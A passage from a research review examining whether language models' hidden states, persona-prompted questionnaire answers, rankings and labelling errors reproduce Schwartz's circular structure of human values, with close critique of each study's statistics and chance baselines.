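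| | COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 |

CAA is the difference between averages. SAS calculates this difference after converting the hidden states into a much longer list of more specific features. SphericalSteer rotates the hidden state instead of adding to it, and ODESteer moves it along a curved path. The other three methods look for a change to the hidden state that makes the model favour the value-expressing answer. Many different changes can do this, so the ones they find need not reflect how the model represents the value. None of these three methods had a significant correlation with the circle.

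The results were similar for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its raw hidden states correlated with the circle at 0.24, the four methods based on differences scored between 0.31 and 0.50, and the three based on outputs scored between −0.05 and 0.11.

Abootorabi and colleagues chose the layer where value-expressing and neutral answers were easiest to separate. Because they did not choose it for its match to the circle, they avoided the bias of reporting only the best of many layers. But the match for colour varies considerably from layer to layer, so the value circle might be clearer at a layer they did not use.

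### How much a correlation of 0.51 shows

Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for their highest correlation. The formula treats the 190 pairs as independent observations, but they come from only 20 directions, so one misplaced direction affects 19 pairs.

Shuffling the labels gives a more realistic p-value. If a model placed the 20 values evenly around a perfect circle but in random order, its similarities would reach a linear correlation of 0.51 with the ideal circle in fewer than one in a thousand shuffles. The best result is therefore very unlikely to be luck, though not nearly as unlikely as the published p-value implies. The correction matters more for the raw hidden states, whose linear correlation was 0.21. A random circle would do at least that well two or three times in a hundred, whereas the standard formula gives four in a thousand.

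As with the questionnaire items, a correlation well above chance doesn't necessarily show that the values are arranged in a circle. None of the methods reached the correlation of 0.61 that sorting the 19 values into Schwartz's four groups would give alone. Abootorabi and colleagues found that values from the same small family were more similar than values from opposing groups, by about 0.40 on average for SAS. But this comparison leaves out pairs from adjacent groups, whose similarity should fall in between if the values form a circle.

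The ideal circle is also a rough substitute for human data, because it assumes even spacing, which is not part of Schwartz's theory. The twentieth value is not in Yeste and Rosso's 19-value circle or in Schwartz's questionnaire, so there are no comparable data on where people's answers would place it.

The order of the values is also open to question. Abootorabi and colleagues place benevolence next to humility and universalism next to self-direction, but the pooled map from 49 cultural groups swaps benevolence and universalism. If we leave out the twentieth value and space the other 19 evenly, the similarities from these two orders correlate at about 0.82. A model that matched the human order perfectly would therefore fall well short of a perfect score. The correlation of 0.74 for embeddings of questionnaire items was measured against actual human correlations, so it isn't directly comparable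 with the 0.51 found here.

### What the labelled examples contribute

Part of the circle could come from the labels people gave the arguments. Touché's 9,324 arguments produced 25,517 examples even after Abootorabi and colleagues removed the poor ones, so the average argument has at least 2.7 value labels. For instance, an argument for keeping a religious holiday might count as an example of both tradition and conformity.

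Suppose a model represents tradition and conformity by two unrelated directions, t and c, of equal length. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the arguments labelled with either value express the other one too. The average for tradition is then t + 0.3c and the average for conformity is c + 0.3t. Their cosine similarity is

(0.3 + 0.3) / (1 + 0.3²) = 0.55.

The two values now look closely related, although the model represents them as unrelated. If crowdworkers tend to label the same argument with neighbouring values, their labels alone would produce something like the circle.

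To check this, Abootorabi and colleagues built a second set of examples that favoured arguments with a single label. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.42 to 0.34 for SAS and from 0.50 to 0.43 for CAA. They point out that the raw hidden states also matched the circle less well with these examples, so the choice of arguments may explain some of the fall. Only about half the examples in the new set had a single label, so shared labels could also account for part of the remaining correlation.

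They also tried six moral foundations from another theory, which groups care and equality in one family and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity in a second. They used only Reddit posts on which at least three trained annotators had agreed on a single foundation, so shared labels can't explain the result. With CAA, foundations in the same family were more similar than those in different families, by 0.10 in both models. The raw hidden states showed almost no difference. This supports the view that value directions capture some real structure, but two families are much simpler than a circle of 20 values.

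Other features of the examples are less concerning. People wrote most of the value-expressing answers and a language model wrote the neutral ones, but this difference is common to all 20 values, so subtracting the average direction should remove most of it. Comparing two answers to the same question also reduces the influence of the question's topic. When Abootorabi and colleagues had a model paraphrase every question and answer, CAA's correlation in Qwen3.5-9B stayed at 0.46.

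The most useful missing control is to calculate how similar two values are from their shared labels alone, without a language model, and compare the result with the circle. Only the structure that the hidden states add to this baseline would be evidence about the model. Abdou and colleagues used word statistics as a similar baseline for colour.

*Value Entanglement* (2026) finds directions for moral, grammatical and economic value by subtracting hidden states for contrasting sentences. It then checks the directions by using them to score separate sets of items that already had ratings. The scores did not correlate significantly with the items' ratings on qualities unrelated to value. The same kind of check would show whether a direction for tradition, say, responds to tradition or just to religious subjects.

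### Model size and instruction tuning

Larger models match the ideal circle better, at least among models of up to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the correlations that Abootorabi and colleagues found with CAA in three model families.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation with the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8, 2, 4, 9 | 0.25, 0.34, 0.41, 0.46 |
| Gemma-3 | 1, 4, 12 | 0.13, 0.30, 0.41 |
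| Qwen2.5 | 7, 14, 32 | 0.24, 0.31, 0.33 |

SphericalSteer improved with model size in the two Qwen families as well. The raw hidden states did not improve steadily, so the trend probably reflects how models distinguish value-expressing answers from neutral ones, not just how they represent the subjects of the arguments.

Factors other than size also matter, since Gemma-4-31B scored 0.38, less than a Qwen3.5 model about an eighth of its size. Small differences between models may also mean little. Abootorabi and colleagues report two correlations for CAA in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.37 when comparing models and 0.50 when comparing methods, and do not explain the difference. This 0.13 gap is larger than the increase from any Qwen3.5 model to the next size up, although it could not easily produce a steady rise with size in three model families.

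Instruction tuning had the opposite effect in Qwen3.5-9B. Every method matched the circle less well in the tuned version, and CAA's correlation fell by almost half. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that further training makes a model preserve less of the value structure it learned from text. If so, training a model to be a useful assistant could also make its representation of values less like people's. But they tested only one pair of base and tuned models, and research on other topics has found no consistent effect of instruction tuning.

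For emotions, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared base and tuned models of three sizes. On average, tuning raised the correlation with valence by 0.06 and lowered the correlation with arousal by 0.08, but neither change was significant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that tuning made different emotions easier to tell apart in a Llama model but harder in a Gemma model. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) found that, in most tasks, tuning three other models did not substantially change which geometric shape best fitted their hidden states. The fall in Qwen3.5-9B may therefore be specific to values, to that model or to the way its developers tuned it.

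This is hard to settle with questionnaires, because base models often continue the text instead of choosing an answer. *STONIC* (2026) compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models, but the base models gave too few usable answers for its main comparisons. Researchers can read hidden states even when a model gives no usable answer, so they could repeat Abootorabi and colleagues' experiment on many more pairs.

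### Chance levels with fewer values

Han and colleagues found two directions for each value in instruction-tuned models, one from ordinary answers and one from answers written under an instruction to prioritise that value. They then separated what the two directions had in common (the shared axis) from what distinguished them (the difference axis).

In Qwen2.5-7B, two dimensions accounted for 72.5 per cent of the variation among the ten shared axes. Ten unrelated directions of equal length would give about 22 per cent, so the values differ mainly along two dimensions. This does not mean they form a circle in those dimensions, let alone one in Schwartz's order.

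Han and colleagues tested the order by using Procrustes alignment to fit the shared axes to the theoretical circle. They report R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. They first tested the four broad groups of values and then all ten values, and repeated both tests with random directions in place of the shared axes.

| Model | Four groups | Four groups, random directions | Ten values | Ten values, random directions |
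|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Han and colleagues describe the match for the four groups as strong, but random directions match nearly as well because four groups have only three possible orders around a circle. If the groups lie at the corners of a square, the correct order has an R² of 1 and each of the other two has an R² of 0.25, so random labels would average 0.5.

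Ten evenly spaced values with random labels would average only about 0.17, so using ten values allows a stricter test. The shared axes score higher than shuffled labels in all three models, but they score clearly higher than random directions only in Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence for Schwartz's order is therefore weak in that model and almost absent in the other two.

The difference axes did not form a circle, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that the shared axes contain the meaning of the values. This is plausible, because the difference axes mainly reflect whether the model was following an instruction. However, Han and colleagues judged the difference axes from a plot, without reporting an R². Since the shared axes often score little better than random directions, the contrast between the shared and difference axes may be smaller than it looks.

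Chance levels matter even more for a result in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues trained a *verifier*, a network that scores how well a possible action suits a person's values and situation. They trained it on business reviews, Reddit comments and records of places people had visited, after an automatic tool had estimated each person's values from these data. The verifier represents each value by a separate list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues plotted these lists in two dimensions and read off the order of the values around the plot. They left out power and security because their measurements were unreliable.

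The remaining eight values form 28 pairs. Zhang and colleagues rotated the observed order to fit Schwartz's as well as possible, then scored it by the share of pairs in the right order. The trained verifier scored 0.75, with 7 pairs in the wrong order. This is hardly better than chance, since a random order of eight values has about 7.9 wrong pairs on average after the best rotation, for a score of 0.72. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the verifier had largely recovered the circle.

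The verifier's reported score of 0.48 before training is not a useful baseline, though it makes the improvement look large. A single order of eight values can't have that score, because possible scores are 1/28 apart and the nearest are 0.46 and 0.50. Even the exact reverse of Schwartz's order would score 0.57 after rotation. The reported score must therefore come from some other calculation.

### Whether steering one value moves the others

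Successful steering shows that a direction affects what a model does, which a correlation with the circle cannot show. But it is weak evidence of how the values are related. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, OPT and SphericalSteer increased the share of value-expressing answers that the model chose by similar amounts (9.6 and 9.4 percentage points), but SphericalSteer's directions matched the circle moderately well, while OPT's did not match it significantly.

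The effects on other values are more informative. If the circle describes how the model uses values, steering it towards tradition should also move it towards conformity and away from stimulation. Abootorabi and colleagues steered the two base models towards each value in turn and measured how often the models then chose the answers expressing each of the other 19.

Because some directions affect every value strongly and some values are easy to influence, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each direction and the average effect on each value. They then averaged the results for each distance between values on the circle, from one step to ten. The score would be 1 if the effects fell steadily with distance. The four methods based on differences between hidden states scored between 0.33 and 0.83 in Qwen3.5-9B and between 0.43 and 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. The methods based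 on outputs scored between 0.08 and 0.20 in Qwen3.5-9B and below zero in Llama-3.1-8B.

The highest scores are impressive, but they rest on only ten distances, and chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.65, positive or negative, 5 per cent of the time. Each distance from one to nine also averages 40 effects, which hides a good deal of variation, so even a score of 0.99 is possible when many individual pairs of values don't fit the theory.

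Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that steering suppresses opposing values, but their corrected scores show only that opposing values gained less than others, or lost more. Suppose that steering towards tradition makes the model choose answers expressing conformity 12 percentage points more often and answers expressing stimulation 4 points more often. If the average increase is 8 points, subtracting it gives corrected scores of +4 for conformity and −4 for stimulation, even though the model chooses stimulation more often than before.

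Shared labels are also a problem for the steering results. If an argument in the test for conformity also expresses tradition, steering towards tradition should make the model more likely to choose it, whether or not the model connects the two values. The steering results are therefore not fully independent of the results for the directions.

Across the 14 combinations of seven methods and two models, those that matched the circle better also had more of the predicted effects on other values (correlation 0.84). But success at steering the target value predicted those effects almost as well (0.78). With only 14 combinations, a difference of 0.06 is far too small to show that matching the circle is the better predictor.

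GPT-4o provides more direct evidence of opposition. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports that steering it towards power lowered its score for universalism by 1.10 and raised its score for achievement by 0.49. The other pairs of compatible and conflicting values tested also moved as Schwartz's theory predicts. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), models steered towards two opposing values at once tended to express one at the expense of the other. In these experiments, unlike those with corrected scores, the conflict appears in the models' answers. However, the models may have learned from their training text which values Schwartz's theory treats as opposites.

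Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a less favourable conclusion in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* They studied 17 traits in two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B. They tested each model without a role and in 100 different roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type. In each case they amplified 25 internal features, one at a time, and recorded the model's answers to a questionnaire. They then used a statistical procedure to infer from the 2,525 sets of scores which traits influence which others.

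Kang and colleagues tested the resulting graph of influences on new roles and questions. When one trait changed, the traits linked to it in the graph also changed in 57 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of steering. For a second graph, meant to represent human values, the figure was 43 to 51 per cent. They conclude that the models' values are structured differently from people's.

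But GPT-4o wrote the second graph when asked to apply Schwartz's theory and common sense, so the graph does not come from human data. It also predicted changes in the models poorly. In all four comparisons, the traits it did not link changed more often than the ones it did. This could mean that the models are unlike people, or that GPT-4o's graph would predict people badly too. Several of the traits, such as anxiety disorder and social cynicism, are not among Schwartz's values. Because Kang and colleagues counted any change in a trait, up or down, their test cannot distinguish values that support each other from values that conflict.

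## The value circle in models' answers and rankings

The human value circle comes from differences between people, so one completed questionnaire cannot show it. To look for the circle in a model's answers, researchers have to make the answers vary. They have requested texts on different subjects, repeated the same question, given the model a name or an occupation, and told it which value to favour. The meaning of a match with the circle depends largely on which method they used.

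### Texts about different values

Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023), in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, ran an early test on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They asked it to elaborate on each of the 57 PVQ-RR items, five times per item. They repeated this with short definitions of the 19 values and with their names alone. In every text, they counted the words that appear in a dictionary of 1,068 value words covering Schwartz's ten original values. For instance, "danger" and "threat" count towards security.

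When the model elaborated on the questionnaire items, its texts for each value contained more words for that value than for any other. Fischer and colleagues then correlated the word counts for the ten values across the texts, drew a map with multidimensional scaling (MDS) and rotated it to fit Schwartz's circle. Depending on the type of prompt, the fit (Tucker's phi) was between 0.83 and 0.92 on the first dimension but only between 0.41 and 0.53 on the second. Universalism was near conformity and security on the map, perhaps because the dictionary counts common words such as "society" and "social" as universalism words.

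Fischer and colleagues also report an overall similarity of 0.92 to 0.93, but this is less impressive than it looks. This score is at least as high as phi on the better dimension and far higher than phi on the other, so it probably compares the distances between values rather than their coordinates. Distances are always positive, which raises such a score whatever the order of the values. Ten values spaced evenly around a circle in random order would score 0.89 on average.

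Even a perfect circle in these counts would only show which values' words appear together. The texts differ in subject, so a correlation between tradition and conformity means that texts about one tend to use words for the other, not that people who favour one tend to favour the other. The experiment is therefore closer to the work on embeddings than to a survey.

### Repeats, names and personas

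Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, treated repeated runs of a model as if they were different respondents. They gave the PVQ-RR to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models, all of which have since been replaced. In each run, the model rated all 57 portraits in one session. They used five kinds of prompt, with 300 runs of each at two *temperatures*, settings that control how random a model's answers are. At 0, the model gives its most likely answer every time, and at 0.7 its answers vary somewhat.

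They turned the 300 sets of scores into a map in the same way as for people, then fitted it to the human map from 49 cultural groups by Procrustes alignment. The table shows the remaining misfit, the sum of squared distances between matching points. Each range covers all six models and both temperatures.

| What the prompt adds to the questionnaire | Misfit with the human map |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
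| An age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| A short character sketch that the model wrote earlier | 0.22–0.58 |
| One value to favour | 0.10–0.23 |

A misfit of 0 is a perfect match, and placing the 19 values evenly but in random order gives an average misfit of about 0.92. With nothing added to the questionnaire, GPT-4 scored 0.92 at temperature 0 and 0.88 at temperature 0.7, so its map was hardly better than a random one.

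The plain questionnaire fails mainly because the 300 runs don't vary the way 300 people would. At temperature 0 they barely differ, and for Gemma 2 27B some values had the same score in every run, so their correlations with other values couldn't be calculated. At 0.7 the runs differ, but only because the model chooses some of its ratings partly at random. A run that happens to give tradition a 5 instead of a 4 won't necessarily rate conformity any higher. Rozen and colleagues also found that the models often rated items about the same value inconsistently.

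The questionnaire also asks how similar each portrait is "to you", which is an odd question for a model. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) addresses this with different instructions. One tells the model to answer as a typical human would, and another tells it to look for something in its own experience as a language model that corresponds to the item. Either might make the ratings more sensible, but repeated runs would still not be a varied population.

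Names and occupations supply some variety, but the results are very uneven. With names, Gemma 2 9B had a misfit of 0.12 at the higher temperature, while Gemini had 0.71 at the lower one. A surname may give some models too little information about a person's values.

Gemini's result also shows that a model can match people's value priorities without reproducing the structure of their values. Its average scores, which Rozen and colleagues list in the 2024 version of their paper, put the values in much the same order of importance as people do, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But the map produced from the same 300 runs had a misfit of 0.71, so the differences between Gemini's simulated people did not follow the circle.

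### Telling the model to favour one value

The best results came from telling the model to answer "as a person that is", followed by a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws" or "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution". Rozen and colleagues call this *value anchoring*. The phrases come from a different values questionnaire, so they do not repeat the items the model has to rate.

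With value anchoring, the coordinates of the models' maps correlated with those of the human map at 0.87 to 0.95. The best of these results are about as good as the match between a typical cultural group and the pooled map in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data. The results also hold when the model sees the items one at a time. The misfit stayed about the same for Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.18, and rose from 0.10 to 0.14 for Llama 3.1 70B.

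To see why anchoring works, Rozen and colleagues reordered each of the 19 sets of ratings to start with the favoured value and continue around the circle, then averaged the sets. The favoured value scored highest, its neighbours nearly as high, and values on the far side of the circle lowest. In five of the six models, the averaged ratings formed a curve resembling a sine wave.

This is almost exactly the population that the cosine model of the value circle assumes. The prompts set the direction in which each simulated person leans and spread these directions evenly around the circle. The language model produces the fall-off on either side of each direction.

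The circle depends on this fall-off. Suppose a model only obeyed the instruction, giving the favoured value a high score and every other value 0. If it favoured each of the 19 values equally often, every pair of values would have the same correlation (−0.06). Conformity would be no closer to tradition than to stimulation, and MDS would not produce a circle.

Gemma 2 9B was the only model that didn't follow the sine wave, but its misfit was only 0.10 to 0.11. Low misfit evidently doesn't require an exact sine wave, as long as neighbouring values rise and fall together.

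The prompts do not fully determine the priority profile either. All six models put the two power values last and tradition just above them, as people do, and their average scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 with the human ones. If the prompts favour each value equally often and nothing else affects the ratings, all the values should have the same average score. Rozen and colleagues' method therefore shows both a model's own overall priorities and how its ratings change when it plays different people.

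### Simulated populations and their behaviour

Real populations are not spread evenly around the circle. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, therefore tried different mixtures of simulated people. They wrote one prompt for each of the ten original values. The prompt for power began "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and then gave a short description of power from Schwartz's theory. Seven models answered a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire 100 times with each prompt.

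One mixture gave each value equal weight. Another three used human data, in which up to 53 per cent of people have no single dominant value. Yehudai and colleagues left these people out of one mixture, divided them equally among the ten values in another, and represented them in the third by a model without a value prompt. A fifth mixture gave more weight to the values for which the model's answers were most human-like.

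Yehudai and colleagues' score is 1 minus the Procrustes misfit, so higher is better. Scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, whereas ten evenly spaced values in random order would average about 0.17. The mixture with unprompted models did best on average, at 0.83, compared with 0.79 for equal weights. They conclude that the choice of mixture matters more than the size of the model. The choice of model matters more than the mixture, however, since averages ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 across the seven models and from 0.79 to 0.83 across the five mixtures. Larger models had no consistent advantage.

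A questionnaire about values is a narrow test, because a model might have learned only how people answer it. Yehudai and colleagues therefore also gave the models five questionnaires or games about behaviour and personality. For each, they correlated every value with every behaviour across the simulated population, then correlated the resulting table with the corresponding table from human studies.

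| Behaviour or trait | Average match with people over seven models |
|---|---|
| Sharing money in a charity game | 0.78 |
| Frequency of everyday actions that express values | 0.73 |
| Big Five personality traits | 0.64 |
| Choice of charitable causes | 0.45 |
| General helpfulness | 0.39 |

These results extend the circle beyond one questionnaire. A model that favours power also makes many of the choices that go with power in people. The match was weakest for general helpfulness (−0.04 in Llama-3-8B), which may reflect how developers train chatbots. If a model describes itself as helpful whatever value it is told to favour, the link between helpfulness and benevolence is harder to see.

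In these tests, the simulated people differ mainly in the value named in the prompt. Yehudai and colleagues also tried a harder version that replaced the named value with a questionnaire filled in by a value-prompted model. To behave consistently, the model had to work out from the 40 ratings what kind of person had given them. The average match with human behaviour fell from 0.59 to 0.42, but the models differed greatly. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better than with the named value (0.68 against 0.66), while Qwen3-235B dropped from 0.56 to 0.17. Some models can evidently recognise a person's priorities from answers and apply them elsewhere, but others behave well only when the prompt names the value.

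### Whether the prompts supply the structure

One could object that such studies build in the circle they find, since researchers choose values from Schwartz's theory, describe them in phrases that values researchers wrote, and measure the answers with Schwartz's own questionnaire. Rozen and colleagues reply that the prompt names only one value and leaves the model to decide how to rate everything else. The simple case above supports them, because a model that only obeyed the instruction would produce equal correlations throughout.

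Still, the model could rate the other values sensibly without having learned anything about people, by scoring each portrait on how similar its meaning is to the phrase in the prompt. Someone who obeys all rules and laws would then get a high score for avoiding offence, because both phrases concern restraint. A population built this way would reproduce the structure of embeddings, which already resembles the human circle. On the scale used here, the best embedding model that Pellert and colleagues tested had a misfit of roughly 0.28.

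All the value-anchored results are better than that, though GPT-4's is only slightly better. More importantly, the ratings are lowest for values on the opposite side of the circle. Obedience and independence are closely related in meaning, so ratings based only on similarity of subject would give a rule-follower a middling score for independence. The models instead rated such opposites as unlike the person, and even less like them than unrelated values. Raw embeddings do not capture this pattern.

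The models may also have been trained on text about Schwartz's theory, and a phrase from a values questionnaire could cue that material. Prompts that mention no value guard against this better. With a random age, gender, occupation and hobby, Gemma 2 27B had a misfit of 0.15, and with names alone Gemma 2 9B reached 0.12. These prompts neither set nor hinted at a direction on the circle. The questionnaire itself might still cue the theory, but the results show that the circle can appear without value prompts. It appeared much less clearly in the other four models, so naming a value either supplies information that these models need or makes the differences between simulated people large enough to measure.

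The objection is therefore right about where the variation comes from but wrong about the relations between values, most of which come from the model. The model has learned how someone with a given priority would probably answer. This is different from having such priorities itself, because the same model will answer as a rule-follower in one run and as a rebel in the next.

### Ten rankings by the same model

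Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, found a much poorer match. They used *Q methodology*, in which people sort statements by importance into columns of fixed size, so they can't rate everything highly. Zheng and colleagues wrote 140 statements of moral principle, such as "Breaking a promise for personal advantage is a serious moral failure". Thirty-five people living in 22 countries sorted them into nine columns, from −4 to +4, with eight statements in each end column.

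Twelve models each ranked the same statements from first to last, ten times at each of two temperatures. Zheng and colleagues divided the rankings into the same nine columns and compared the models with people using Procrustes similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, and representational similarity analysis (RSA). The table shows the results at temperature 0, ordered by how well each model's ten rankings agreed with one another.

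| Model | Average correlation between its ten rankings | Procrustes similarity to people | RSA with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.76 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
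| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.997 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 1.00 | undefined | undefined |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | undefined | undefined |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | undefined | undefined |

No score at the higher temperature was above the best ones here. Two unrelated sets of coordinates for 140 statements would have a Procrustes similarity of about 0.1 after the best rotation, so several models did no better than chance.

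But the human map reflects disagreements between people with different outlooks, while a model's map reflects how that one model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. For the people, Zheng and colleagues looked for groups who had sorted the statements in similar ways. They found three shared viewpoints, which they call Empathic Protection, Civic Decency and Liberty & Accountability. Each statement's coordinates are its scores on these three viewpoints. For a model, they used principal component analysis to find the main ways its ten rankings differed.

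Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting each statement's average rank, which removes any preference that stays the same in every run. If a model always ranks keeping promises 5th and protecting forests 60th, but sometimes swaps the statements in 70th and 71st place, only the swap remains. A model that perfectly reproduced one of the human viewpoints in all ten runs would have no map, and its score would be undefined. Scores were undefined for 5 of the 24 combinations of model and temperature, because the ten rankings were identical or nearly so.

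If this mismatch matters, the most consistent models should score worst, because their rankings differ only in trivial ways. The scores fit this prediction. Over the 19 combinations with a score, the agreement among a model's rankings correlates at −0.82 with its Procrustes similarity to people. Zheng and colleagues treat consistency and similarity to people as separate properties. But it would be strange if becoming more consistent made a model's values less human, and a simpler explanation is that the method depends on inconsistency.

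A fair human counterpart would be one person sorting the statements ten times. Psychologists have begun to study how values vary within a person. In *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021) point out that researchers have confirmed the circle mostly in differences between people, and argue that differences within a person need a separate interpretation. In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues recorded the values behind 13,873 everyday acts by 374 people, or about 37 acts each. These acts are not quite comparable to repeated runs of a model, because people's circumstances change between acts, whereas each run starts from the same prompt.

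But the source of variation does not explain everything. Zheng and colleagues also compared each model's average ranking with the three human viewpoints, a comparison that does not depend on differences between runs. The best correlation with any viewpoint was typically 0.14 and never above 0.33, far below the rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 that Rozen and colleagues found for average priorities.

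Part of the reason may be that ranking 140 statements at once is hard to do reliably, and unreliable rankings can't consistently match people's rankings closely. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its new average ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

The human sorts are also puzzling. The 22 people who define the largest viewpoint, Empathic Protection, jointly put eight statements in the lowest column, which participants were told to use for "extremely unacceptable" principles. These eight include the statements that a society with high levels of homelessness and hunger is failing morally, and that unequal pay for the same work is unjust. Most of the 140 statements are principles that nearly everyone accepts, but the fixed columns forced people to place 56 statements below neutral. Some participants may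 also have judged the situation a statement describes, such as homelessness, rather than the principle. Leaving out any one participant hardly changed the viewpoints, but this check would not detect a misunderstanding that many participants shared.

Finally, the statements cover the value circle unevenly. Forty-two express universalism-concern, only one expresses hedonism, and none expresses stimulation, humility or power-resources. With so few statements on one side, the experiment could hardly have found the whole circle in people or models. To test models on equal terms with people, researchers could have each model rank a balanced set of statements many times, each time as a different person, and then look for shared viewpoints among those rankings as they do among human ones.

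### Which values models confuse

Mistakes can show which values a model treats as similar, just as the flavours people confuse show which ones taste alike. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten original values, and asked which value each text expressed most clearly. Only the texts vary, so the experiment needs neither simulated people nor repeated runs.

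Twenty models gave enough usable answers to analyse. They chose the expected value 68.3 per cent of the time, and 50.9 per cent of their 6,153 errors fell on a neighbouring value. To estimate the share expected by chance, Chetvergov and colleagues shuffled each model's wrong answers while keeping the number of errors for each value and the model's general tendency to choose certain labels. Only 24.4 per cent of the shuffled errors fell on neighbours. Opposite values accounted for 6.4 per cent of the real errors, compared with 10.8 per cent by chance.

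When the model confused the expected value with a neighbouring one, the expected value was its second or third choice 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.2 per cent for other errors. When GPT-3.5 made mistakes in matching colours without labels, it likewise usually chose a similar colour.

Unlike similarity ratings, confusions can be more common in one direction than the other. The models labelled 29.5 per cent of universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9 per cent of benevolence texts as universalism. The typical error was to read concern for everyone as kindness towards particular people. The models also took tradition for conformity in 13.7 per cent of cases and made the reverse mistake in 2.3 per cent. They confused stimulation and hedonism in both directions, at 18.2 and 14.5 per cent.

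The formula that converts confusions between tastes into similarities hides these differences, because it multiplies the two directions together. For universalism and benevolence it gives

√(0.295 × 0.029 / (0.475 × 0.818)) = 0.15,

where the lower two numbers are the shares of texts that the models labelled correctly. For stimulation and hedonism it gives at least 0.20, even though neither confusion is as common as mistaking universalism for benevolence. A circle has only one distance between two values, so it cannot represent a one-way confusion at all.

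These results concern the meaning of the texts, not anyone's priorities. Models tend to treat neighbouring values as similar, and judging similarity is closer to judging colours than answering any questionnaire about what matters to a person would be. The prompt named Schwartz, so the models could have drawn on his theory, although the theory does not predict the direction of a confusion.

The texts may also favour the models, because two other language models chose the expected labels and Chetvergov and colleagues kept only the texts on which those two agreed. At least one of two human annotators supported the label for 95 per cent of the texts, and both did for 61.1 per cent. The pattern of errors remained when the analysis included only the texts that both annotators had confirmed.

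People find the task hard too, since the two annotators chose the same value for only 62.4 per cent of the texts. The models' errors can be compared directly with the annotators' disagreements, as perception researchers do for tastes and sounds. If people also read universalism as benevolence far more often than the reverse, the models' one-way errors would match a pattern in human judgement that the circle leaves out.

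## Value factors found without assuming the human categories

Almost all experiments on values so far began with Schwartz's categories, and a questionnaire about his 19 values can only produce scores for those 19. If chatbots differed mainly in how much weight they give to accuracy, which is not on the list, the questionnaire would miss this difference or record it as a difference in another value, such as conformity to rules, and no later analysis of the scores could recover it.

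Questionnaires can also pick up differences they were not designed to measure. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* analyses 50 models' answers to 45 human questionnaires on personality, values, emotion and other subjects. A single component explains 47.1 per cent of the variation in scores between models, and the next explains 12.0 per cent. Models that score high on the first component more readily endorse statements about inner experience and less readily endorse socially desirable ones. Two models can therefore score differently on an empathy scale partly because one is more willing to claim feelings.

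The *psycho-lexical approach* in psychology, based on the lexical hypothesis, starts from the words people use to describe one another rather than from a fixed list. Researchers collect these words from dictionaries, remove synonyms and have many people rate themselves on each one. Factor analysis then finds groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together. A word's *loading* on a factor is roughly its correlation with that factor. The Big Five came from this approach, whereas Schwartz began with a theory of what individuals and societies need.

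The factors still depend on the data analysed. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applies factor analysis to records of models carrying out tasks, and its six factors describe working habits and style, such as how often a model uses words like "never" and "always".

### Five factors from 693 simulated assistants

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to chatbots. They began with text that models had already written, much of it in reply to requests for advice. One language model cut the text into short statements that express a value, and another named the values behind each statement. Together with a list from earlier work, this gave 127,407 labels and 1,183 distinct values. They then merged values with similar meanings, leaving 123.

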